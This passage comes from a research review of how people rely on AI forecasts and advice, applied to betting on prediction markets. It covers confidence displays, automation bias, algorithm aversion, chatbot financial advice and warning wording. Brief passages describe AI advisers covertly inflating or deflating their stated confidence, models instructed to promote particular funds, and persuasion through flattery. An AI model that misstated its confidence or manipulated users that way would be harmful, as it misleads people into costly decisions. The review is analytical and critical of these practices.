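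A useful confidence measure should be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, and readers' estimates were higher about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers compared long explanations (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) with shorter ones and with bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers of long explanations ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time, against 57% for readers of bare statements, a difference too small to show that long explanations made judgement worse.

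Readers gave lower estimates of the chance that the model was right after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, these estimates became better calibrated, and readers could more often tell right answers from wrong ones. However, readers' own answers didn't become more accurate, since few of them knew enough to improve on the model.

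The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and the questions had known answers. The result on length still matters for betting, because a chatbot can easily write four paragraphs about a team's form for a 60% forecast based on very little information. A user may take the length as evidence that the forecast is reliable and stake more.

An AI's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of about 80%. People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's average while they worked with it, and part of that shift remained when they worked alone again.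 Their accuracy didn't change.

The shift in participants' confidence was fairly small, and immediate feedback reduced it. It happened whether the AI advised, shared the decision or made the decision itself. Participants averaged 64% accuracy without the AI, so someone of average accuracy whose confidence settled near 80% would have been overconfident by about 16 points. Similarly, a bettor who spends an evening reading well-calibrated 80% forecasts about strong favourites may become too sure of her own picks in closer matches, especially since she gets little immediate feedback on them.

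### Whether to adjust the number

So far, we have assumed that a commentator should display its best estimate. Some researchers argue that displaying a different number can lead to better decisions, because people don't respond to probabilities in proportion.

The best-known account of this is prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The standard formula for the weight that someone gives to a stated probability *p* is

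*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers estimate from people's choices. At γ = 1, people take probabilities at face value.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, applied this formula in reverse. They first calibrated a model's probability, then displayed the number that people should perceive as that probability. With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a calibrated 60% appears as about 71%, 55% as about 64%, and 10% as less than 5%.

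In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, and gained or lost up to 10 cents depending on whether the borrower repaid. Calibration alone had little effect on how closely people's ratings followed the displayed numbers. Adding the prospect-theory adjustment significantly raised the correlation in both experiments, but people did not report trusting the model more.

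This is a serious argument for adjusting the confidence an AI displays. If users routinely treat 71% as 60%, an honest 60% will make them too cautious. Nizri and colleagues also cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI overstated its confidence.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) argues instead that the AI should understate its confidence. In its experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They first practised on 100 images with feedback, then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each judgement, and finally worked without the AI. A $4 bonus depended on their Brier score in the last stage. The AI was about 94% accurate for every group, but one group saw underconfident probabilities, another saw calibrated ones, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

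The novices' answers were too extreme at first, and only the cautious display changed this. Calibration error (where zero is perfect) fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among novices who saw it, while the other groups barely improved. A calibrated display could not make novices more cautious because the system was right 94% of the time, which justified probabilities close to certainty. Its probabilities were within 10 points of 0 or 100% on more than 80% of images.

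The benefit was limited, since people who saw the cautious display didn't get better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. They seem to have learned only to be less certain in general. Still, that could help a bettor who gives her own picks an 80% chance of winning when they win 60% of the time.

Nizri and colleagues raise a calibrated 60%, while a display meant to teach caution would lower it. A company would first have to decide whether it wanted users to follow the AI more closely or to become less sure of themselves. Neither aim is the same as helping users make money. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed the displayed numbers, and a bettor can do so and still lose money.

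Adjustment causes more trouble when users compare the number with a price. Suppose the 55-cent contract is priced correctly. The adjusted forecast is 64%, so the user sees a seven-point edge after fees when her expected loss is 2 cents per contract. The formula raises every probability between about 40% and 100%, so it would create an apparent edge on a large share of fairly priced contracts.

The false gap between the forecast and the price remains even if the bettor perceives the adjusted 64% as 55%, as intended, because by the same formula she will perceive a 55% chance implied by the price as about 49%. And if she subtracts one figure from the other, as many bettors would, she doesn't apply any psychological discount at all.

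The error grows when the user calculates a stake. If the estimate is 60%, displaying 71% raises her Kelly stake from 7.0% of her bankroll to 32.6%. As with a misread "likely", she would lose money over time even if the estimate is right. She also doesn't know that the commentator is deliberately displaying a number other than its estimate.

Adjusted probabilities also don't add up to 100%. If one semi-finalist has a 60% chance and the other 40%, the adjusted figures are about 71% and 40%, which total 111%. A user who asked about both teams would reasonably conclude that the system was broken.

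Understating confidence doesn't necessarily make bettors cautious either, because moving a forecast towards 50% raises the apparent chances of long shots. A cautious bettor would move the forecast towards the market price instead. If a commentator moves every probability a quarter of the way to 50%, a team with a 10% chance appears to have a 20% chance. A contract on that team that costs 14 cents, including the fee, then appears to make an average profit of 6 cents but actually loses 4 cents on average.

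*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* argues that its result "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty", that the calibrated probability should remain available, and that any altered signal should be explicit. A betting app could follow this by showing the altered signal in a separate practice mode for users who want to improve their own estimates. It should display the calibrated number beside a live price.

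### Ranges, labels and pictures

A commentator can leave its estimate unchanged and show its doubt in a separate label, such as "low confidence". *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) tested such labels in three experiments with 923 people and real bonuses.

Participants played a grid operator who had to decide whether to cut the power before strong winds could start a fire. They saw a chart of past wind speeds and a shaded range for the next hour. In the first experiment, there was either a caption describing the forecasters' confidence as high or low, or no caption. A correct decision earned 5 cents, cutting the power cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind crossed the danger line cost 10 cents. With those payoffs, cutting the power was worthwhile if the wind had more than a 35% chance of crossing the line.

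A "low" confidence label made people more likely to cut the power when the charted probability was 25%, and less likely to cut it when the probability was 50% or 75%. A "high" label had little effect. The researchers had set the outcomes to match the charted probabilities, so both effects of the "low" label were mistakes under the game's rules. The results don't establish how much a forecaster's doubt should change such a decision outside the game.

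The "low" label seems to have made people less decisive, but not necessarily more careful. If a contract costs 57 cents with the fee, a "low" label on a 60% forecast might discourage a user from making a marginal bet. But on a 50% forecast, the same label might make her more willing to buy a contract she should leave alone. Telling her to move her estimate towards the price would be clearer, because she would know which way to adjust.

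In the other two experiments, Fygenson and colleagues used blurred, faded or coloured symbols, or applied similar effects to the chart itself. Several worked about as well as text, and the researchers found no overall evidence that symbols beside the chart worked better. Participants associated the traffic-light colours with danger much more strongly than they did the other symbols. A green "high confidence" badge on a betting app could therefore suggest that the bet is safe.

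Ranges have a similar problem, because their width depends on a choice that users may not notice. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier work with the same power-cut task, in which people acted more cautiously after seeing a range with a 95% chance of containing the wind speed than after seeing one with a 50% chance. Participants seem to have checked whether the range crossed the danger line. Suppose a chatbot's estimate is 60% with a typical error of 5 points. A 50% range would be about 57–63%, and a 95% range would be about 50–70%. The first starts at the user's full cost of 57 cents, and the second extends well below it. She may buy the contract after seeing the first and refuse it after seeing the second, although the evidence is the same. A commentator that gives a range therefore has to say how often the range should contain the right value.

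The ranges in most of these studies also describe quantities such as wind speed, earnings or vote share. A match that can't end in a draw has only two outcomes, so a range of "55–65%" can only describe uncertainty about the probability of a win. Readers may not realise this, and the experiments on wind forecasts don't show whether they would.

Graphics can show more directly how uncertain an outcome is. A quantile dot plot divides a forecast's probability equally among a fixed number of dots, so with 20 dots, each represents 5%. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible result, so viewers see how much results vary. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) cites a study using a hypothetical election, which found that text summaries and dot plots kept the most trust over time, but warns that rankings of such displays may not hold for other tasks.

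For a yes-or-no contract, the simplest version would be 100 dots with 60 coloured in and a mark at 57, the number of wins in 100 needed to break even. This would show how small a three-point edge is. The design is plausible, but the studies of wind and elections do not prove that it would improve betting decisions.

Results from display experiments also depend on what participants have to decide. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) criticises studies that don't give people enough information to work out the best decision. In one of its examples, people imagined living in a district and saw election forecasts for it as a table, a static graphic or an animation. Under the paper's payoffs, not voting scores 0.25 more than voting, whichever candidate wins. Unless a single vote can change the result, the forecast shouldn't affect the decision, so differences between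 the displays can't show which one helps people decide better. Fygenson and colleagues avoided this problem by explaining the payoffs and how they had generated the forecasts. A betting experiment could avoid it too, because the price and the payout already define the decision.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Limited evidence suggests that users are less likely to abandon a commentator that admits doubt than companies may fear. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes a study in which people took better precautions when weather maps showed ranges instead of single-value forecasts, and were just as willing to use the same type of forecast again. It also describes a study of COVID-19 forecast maps in which trust rose as the maps included more models, then levelled off and even declined as they became more complicated. Giving a range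 is therefore unlikely to put users off, but showing many competing forecasts at once might.

Expressing doubt seems to make a message less persuasive in some settings. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* refers to an earlier attempt to correct people's false beliefs about the other political party, in which highlighting uncertainty in the data weakened the correction. It may be good for a betting commentator to be less persuasive when the evidence for a bet is weak.

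The study closest to everyday use, *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024), followed 51 gig drivers with an AI tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. The researchers expected that showing pessimistic and optimistic estimates would reduce trust, because drivers would see how far off the tool could be. They report that these ranges increased trust. This is weak evidence, because the drivers were spread over four designs and another version of the paper reports no significant differences in trust between the designs. Drivers' trust also depended on how accurate they thought the estimates had been, which is hard for a bettor to judge after a few matches.

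The type of admission probably matters. The drivers saw how much their earnings might vary. The people with the city photographs learned that the AI's confidence scores were wrong, and this lowered their trust in answers that were still right 70% of the time. "About 60%, based on three news articles" is closer to what the drivers saw. "Our percentages tend to be too high" is an admission that the scores are wrong, and a company can avoid needing it by correcting the percentages.

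Trust is also a poor measure of whether a display helps. Nizri and colleagues changed people's behavior without changing their reported trust. Chen and colleagues found that hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. The hedged version replaced "it is estimated that you will earn" with a statement of what a driver following the schedule would earn "on average". If bettors react the same way, cautious wording could lead them to place more bets on a forecast that is no more accurate.

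## Studies of how far people follow automated advice

People can rely on advice they don't much trust, so other researchers measure reliance itself, meaning how far people change a decision after seeing advice. Their results seem to conflict. Many people accept automated advice without checking it, yet many also abandon a good forecaster after seeing it make a mistake, and the same bettor could do both in one evening.

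### Automation bias

Research on over-reliance, or following advice more than its accuracy warrants, began in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. As these became more automated, operators spent less time reading instruments and more time supervising computers that read them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it (an error of commission if the recommendation is wrong) or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission).

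Researchers often measure both errors in simulators. A volunteer flies a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that is nearly always right, and can still see the ordinary gauges. The experimenters then make the aid miss an event or recommend the wrong action. The gauges show the mistake, so a volunteer who goes along with the aid has probably stopped checking them.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on how people use automated aids. They found that people who were doing several tasks at once monitored automation too little when the manual tasks competed for their attention. Experts made the same errors as novices, and training did little to prevent them. Parasuraman and Manzey explain these errors mainly by limited attention. Even a pilot who knows that an aid can fail has to divide their attention, and may give less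 of it to an aid that has been right hundreds of times.

A bettor commits an error of commission if she buys the 55-cent contract because a chatbot said 60%, without checking anything else. She commits an error of omission if she misses the goalkeeper's injury because she relied on the chatbot to mention it and never looked at the team sheet. The second error is harder to notice because nothing on the screen is false. Unlike the pilot, she can't check the advice against a gauge, because none shows the true probability. The closest thing she has is the market price.

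### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people can also rely on algorithms too little. In their first experiment, 361 people were told that they would use application data to predict how well business students did. Some first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model, each followed by the true result. Others saw how their own forecasts turned out, saw both sets, or saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. The bonus paid $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth.

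People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate than people's. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. This happened even in a task where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

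Real payments didn't remove people's aversion to the model. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, and people's own forecasts $1.38. Another experiment compared payment rules, and people were least likely to choose the model when they could earn money by getting within 20 percentiles of the truth. The easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts, without changing their confidence in the model's. Someone who wins often because she mostly bets on strong favourites may overrate her judgement in the same way.

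A bettor will soon see even a well-calibrated commentator fail, since there is a 78% chance that at least one of three 60% forecasts will be wrong. Participants in the experiments who rejected the automated forecast had to use their own, which was worse. A bettor who gives up on the commentator can also stop betting, which saves her the fees on fairly priced contracts. She is worse off if she keeps betting on hunches that are less accurate than the forecasts she rejected.

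### Preferring an algorithm to other people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured reliance on a continuous scale. Participants made an estimate, saw some advice and then revised their estimate. The weight they gave to the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

so it is 0% for someone who ignores the advice and 100% for someone who adopts it completely.

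In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. All saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. People gave the advice a weight of 45% when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from other people. The preference for algorithms also appeared in forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

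A difference of this size could decide whether someone bets. Suppose a user starts from the market's 55% and then sees a forecast of 60%. If she gives the forecast a 45% weight, her estimate rises to 57.25%, just above her full cost of 57 cents. If she thinks the same 60% came from other fans and gives it a 30% weight, her estimate rises only to 56.5% and she has no reason to buy.

Whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes explains much of the apparent conflict with Dietvorst's results. In Logg's experiments, they hadn't. In Dietvorst's, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Both teams rewarded accuracy, so money doesn't explain the difference, though no participant could lose their own savings.

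How far people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated one of Dietvorst's tasks without showing any past results, and 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another person's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. When forecasting business and world politics, 70 national security professionals gave less weight to all advice than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate than them when the advice came from an algorithm. The evidence about accuracy is weak because there were only three such forecasts. A professional gambler may be right to ignore a chatbot if it is less accurate than the price.

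*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts, even slightly. A betting app could let users move a 60% forecast up or down by a few points with a slider. This might keep them from abandoning a good forecaster, but it could equally make them more attached to a bad one.

### Financial advice from language models

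About half of the people surveyed for *AI Financial Advice* (2026) said they had used language models for personal financial advice. The experiments on how people respond to such advice mostly concern savings and investments, and a betting study might give different results.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave the most precise estimate of how far people follow automated advice. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, then showed them an AI's recommendation and let them revise. Participants earned a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won (very roughly 40 cents to $22), depending on how their chosen portfolio performed in a simulation. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o, though both models had received the same information.

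About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Of all participants, 81% changed something, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. The advice changed how much risk people took, but it didn't detectably improve their expected return for a given level of risk.

If bettors responded similarly, the choice of chatbot could matter more than the edge. Suppose one chatbot gives a team a 60% chance and another gives it 50%. Their users' estimates would differ on average by 37% of that gap, or 3.7 points, which is more than the three-point edge in the running example. The same model can also give different advice to different users. When Choi and colleagues sent each model the same request 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo's most common portfolio appeared 32 times and GPT-4o's appeared 16 times.

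Participants were poor at comparing the advice with their own choices. After the task, 27% believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's. The researchers calculated that this was true for about 3%. Participants who wrongly believed this revised their portfolios as much as others did, but moved less towards the recommendation.

People can prefer an adviser for its manner even when its advice is worse. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people play investors with assigned preferences and discuss individual shares with a language model. A financial expert had already scored how well each share suited each type of investor. Participants did not seem to notice how good the advice was. They were more satisfied with an extroverted, agreeable adviser than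 with a conscientious one, and felt more trust in it, although its advice was worse. Because they were playing assigned roles, they may have been less alert than people investing their own money. Even so, a company that chooses its betting assistant's personality by user ratings could end up with a less accurate assistant.

Human involvement can also increase reliance. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested AI investment advice with customers of a large savings bank. According to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, customers followed the advice more closely when a banker acted as gatekeeper, because a person's involvement made them more comfortable with the decision. The bankers didn't necessarily make the advice worse, but a betting app that adds "checked by our analysts" to a forecast might increase reliance in the same way even if the analysts change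 nothing.

Some assistants may also have instructions to favour certain bets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contains a test that researchers could adapt to study this. Participants divide a sum between a stable fund and a risky one, talk to a model instructed to promote one of the funds, and then divide the money again. In a betting version, the change between the two decisions would measure how much a sportsbook influences users by telling its assistant what to promote.

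### Noticing that the advice is wrong

The clearest evidence on bad advice comes from a study that used reasoning questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

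Without that feedback, a model that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, and a model that was always right persuaded them 38%. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. People relied heavily on the model from the start and cut back only when they saw that it was wrong, rather than starting out sceptical and gradually gaining trust in good models. In another of the experiments, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

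A model's good record did little to protect participants from a later error. In the first experiment, some participants had a model that was right in four conversations and then argued for a wrong answer in the fifth. Their confidence moved towards its answer about as much as it did among all participants whose model had started with four right answers. A betting commentator whose 60% forecasts are calibrated has a 13% chance of getting its first four picks right. Among 10,000 users who each follow different matches, about 1,300 would see this and might then accept a bad fifth tip.

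Vague advice makes it even harder to judge how far to move. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI told people whether someone in an image was more likely to be over or under 21, but gave no probability. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the hidden way the AI reached its verdict.) The paper suggests that people stuck to their first view in proportion to their confidence, and reacted differently to advice that agreed with them than to advice that disagreed. A fan who already expects her team to win may therefore take "more likely to win" as support for her own estimate, whether the chatbot's estimate is 51% or 80%.

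### What a fluent explanation does

Explanations can also raise people's confidence in their own answers without making those answers more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

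The result was different for written logic questions from a law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and had picked the questions so that those answers were right six times out of ten.

| What participants saw | Accepted right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
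| Answer and AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations helped most, and only the people who saw them did better than the AI alone. Even they failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers. In a similar test with visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's explanations corrected 16.2% of its errors, while people who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%. The groups were small, and the differences fell just short of statistical significance.

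A likely reason for the contrast is that a logic question, unlike a betting forecast, contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A user can check whether a striker is injured, but she can't tell from an explanation of the injury whether the team's chance of winning is 60% or 55%. Explanations of forecasts may therefore help her catch factual errors while making her too confident in the number.

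Explanations don't always increase reliance. Choi and colleagues gave half of their participants a short rationale for the recommended portfolio. Participants adopted 41% of the advice with the rationale and 32% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Conversation may be more persuasive than a short written rationale. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, talking to a model changed more people's minds than a one-line statement of its answer did, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing them.

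### Asking users for their own estimate first

Asking users for their own probability before showing them the AI's is one way to make them think. Most of the experiments above used this order, including those by Logg, Choi and Jones. Their figures therefore come from people who had already committed to an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot "who will win?" without first making an estimate may follow its forecast more closely.

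The main drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's answer is that they hold on to a bad first answer. In the three-step puzzle experiment, each extra point of initial confidence went with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so accepting all its answers would probably have raised their accuracy well above the 49.8% they achieved. All participants answered first, so the experiment can't show how much of the shortfall came from doing so.

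The effect on a bettor depends on her own initial estimate. Suppose the chatbot's forecast is 60% and she gives it a weight of 45%. If she started at 50%, she ends at 54.5% and doesn't buy. If she is a fan who started at 75%, she ends at about 68%, and her Kelly stake is 26% of her bankroll instead of the 7% that the chatbot's forecast would justify. Asking users what they know that the price doesn't already reflect would give them a better starting point than asking for a number from scratch.

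Another option is to divide the work between the person and the AI. Cohen and colleagues calculated from existing puzzle answers that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. The rule doesn't carry over directly to betting. It would favour the AI's forecasts on strong favourites, but a team with a 90% chance is a poor purchase at 90 cents plus the fee.

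### A live bet

A user placing a live bet (one made during the match) may be watching the game, following the changing price and reading the AI's summary at once. This kind of divided attention makes people monitor automation too little. If the forecast sits beside the "buy" button, she can also act on it without being prompted to check it.

An out-of-date forecast is especially dangerous here because the more her team's chances have fallen since it was made, the better a bet on them looks. Suppose the chatbot gave her team a 60% chance before kick-off, when the contract cost 55 cents. The team then has a player sent off and the price falls to 40 cents, which correctly reflects the new chance, but the app still shows 60%. After the 2-cent fee, her apparent edge has grown from three points to 18, and her Kelly stake from 7% to 31% of her bankroll. If her bankroll is $1,000, she would bet $310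 and lose about $15 on average.

Choosing a maximum price before the match doesn't solve this problem. If she leaves an offer to buy at 50 cents open, the people most eager to accept it will be those who have just seen the red card. The app would have to withdraw its forecast, and ideally warn her about any open offer, as soon as the match changes or the price moves sharply. With only a time stamp, she would have to notice the problem herself when her attention is already divided.

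A forced delay before each purchase would give her time to check, but in a live market the price may rise while she waits. Suppose half the tips are good, with a true chance of 60%, and half are bad, with a true chance of 55%. If she buys immediately at a full cost of 57 cents, she gains an average of 3 cents on each good tip and loses 2 on each bad one. If the price rises by a cent during the delay, she gains only 2 cents on each good tip and loses 3 on each bad one. The delay then helps her only if it stops more than two-thirds of the bad purchases without stopping any good ones. Before kick-off, the price may barely move for an hour, so a delay would be worthwhile even if it stopped only a few bad purchases.

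## Experiments on warnings, disclosures and cited sources

A warning is easier to add than a delay, and it doesn't make the user miss a better price. Sellers of investments and gambling have attached warnings to their products for decades, so many of the relevant experiments predate chatbots. Several standard wordings have turned out to have very little effect.

### Past performance

Fund companies advertise funds that have done well lately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires these advertisements to say that past returns don't guarantee future ones. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested this warning and found that it had little effect. They also tested a stronger warning, that funds with better past returns than their peers "generally do not outperform them in the future". According to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010),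 this worked better but still didn't fully dissuade the students in the experiment. The researchers thought even this result was probably too favourable, because the students read the advertisements more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine would.

The SEC's standard warning says only that good returns might not continue, so an investor can agree with it and still expect them to. Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, ran seven experiments and found that people understood the warning but believed in a "hot hand", meaning that a run of success would go on. *Needed*, a summary of the work from the USC Marshall business school, says that warnings should call past performance irrelevant.

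Suppose a tip service advertises that seven of its last ten tips won, and adds that past results don't guarantee future wins. If it recommends correctly priced 55-cent contracts, and so has no edge, it will still win at least seven of ten about 27% of the time. If it covers five sports, there is about a 79% chance that at least one has such a record, and the service will probably advertise that one. Customers who were given the 27% figure would see how little the record proves.

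A betting commentator shouldn't copy the stronger fund warning word for word, though, because calling all past performance irrelevant would be false. A record of ten tips is nearly worthless, but a record of 1,100 comparable forecasts can show whether a commentator beats the price. Taha asked why data should "be permitted in the first place" if a good disclosure is one that gets people to disregard it, which suggests leaving out the short record altogether.

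### Stating the loss as a loss

Operators can describe a casino game's average cost in two equivalent ways. "This game has an average percentage payout of 90%" gives the return to the player, and "this game keeps 10% of all money bet on average" gives the house edge. The British regulator lets operators choose between them. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that 45.6% of UK online gamblers picked the correct meaning of the return-to-player wording from four options, compared with 66.5% for the house-edge wording. Gamblers who read the house-edge wording also tend to think they are less likely to win.

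Both versions describe a long-run average, which may differ greatly from one evening's results. Newall, Walasek and Ludvig therefore tested a "volatility warning" as well as the change to house-edge wording. The idea came from a 2018 Australian court case in which a judge found return-to-player information confusing for gamblers. One version of the warning says that a game takes millions of plays to approach its average return.

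Someone can understand a label perfectly and still bet just as much, so evidence on spending is more useful for this report than evidence on comprehension. In *House edge information and a volatility warning lead to reduced gambling expenditure*, Newall, Byrne and colleagues (2022) measured spending and found that it fell. House-edge wording is therefore one of the few changes with evidence from gambling behaviour as well as from comprehension tests.

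A commentator can give the house edge on a 55-cent contract only by assuming that the market price is right, because nobody knows the team's true chance. On that assumption, the 2-cent fee means the user loses an average of 2 cents on every 57 she spends, so the equivalent sentence is "if the market price is right, this bet costs you about $3.50 per $100". Someone who spent $600 on such bets, roughly the six-week average in Pew Research Center's sample, would lose about $21. The figure for the two-match combination bet described earlier is about $9 per $100.

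A volatility warning for bettors could also use real numbers. Suppose a user buys one contract at a full cost of 57 cents on each of 46 matches, the typical number of trades in the same sample. If the true chance is 60% in every match, as the commentator forecast, she still has about a 37% chance of ending up behind. If the true chance is only 55% in every match, so that the forecasts are worthless to her, she has about a 36% chance of ending up ahead. Telling her this might stop her from trusting a bad commentator after six good weeks, or doubling her stakes to recover her losses after six bad ones.

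Safer-gambling slogans such as "gamble responsibly" ask people to behave differently without giving a cost or a probability, and there is reason to doubt that such requests work. Green reviewed 18 experiments relevant to the disclaimers that governments require in advertising. The messages increased confusion in every experiment that examined it, and they were ineffective or harmful in all 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions. Telling people to change or avoid a behaviour often had the opposite effect. The review covers advertising in general, so it doesn't show how any particular slogan affects stakes, and its findings are more negative than the results for the stronger fund warning and the house-edge wording.

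### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Some commentators earn more when their users bet. Requiring them to disclose this, as US investment advisers have to, can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest generally didn't discount the advice enough, and that disclosure could make the advice more biased.

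The paper gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The first is strategic, since an adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice can inflate it to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which people who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to act in their own interest. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain and colleagues, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

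Suppose a tipster thinks a team has a 55% chance of winning but says 60% because an exchange pays him for each trade. A user who doesn't know about the payment believes 60%. The tipster then discloses the payment and raises his forecast to 65%, and the user subtracts three points. Her new estimate of 62% is further from the tipster's real opinion than her first one, though she may think she has corrected for the bias.

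Later work suggests that this depends on the setting. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that laboratory results are mixed, and that in some experiments feedback, sanctions and professional norms appear to limit the perverse effect. They are sceptical of the more encouraging results because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers with reputations to protect told clients about the value of jars of coins. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

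Betting commentators probably face less competitive pressure to be accurate than advisers whose mistakes are easy to see. A user needs about 150 results to notice that events forecast at 60% happen only 52% of the time, and most users will have stopped following the commentator by then. The case for relying on reputation would be stronger if commentators published their records.

The advisers in this research were people, and adding a line about payments doesn't by itself change what a forecasting model produces. But people write the model's instructions and decide which tips to promote, and they could respond to disclosure much as the human advisers did. The more direct worry is that users don't discount enough. In the running example, they lose their whole edge if the paid tips come true three percentage points less often than stated. Users can't tell from "We may receive compensation from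 our partners" how much to discount. A commentator could instead publish separate records for the tips it earns money from and the tips it doesn't.

### Disclaimers in chatbots

Chatbots usually carry more general warnings. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one in an experiment with 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. Correct answers earned small bonuses. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it, since the model might not know the full context. Another group saw advice with the words the model was least sure of highlighted, and a third group saw only the reasoning, without the final answer.

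The results below are for logic questions on which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. The other two made people more sceptical of wrong advice but seem to have made them more sceptical of right advice too. The evidence for the reminder is fairly weak, because the result only just reached significance and was one of many comparisons.

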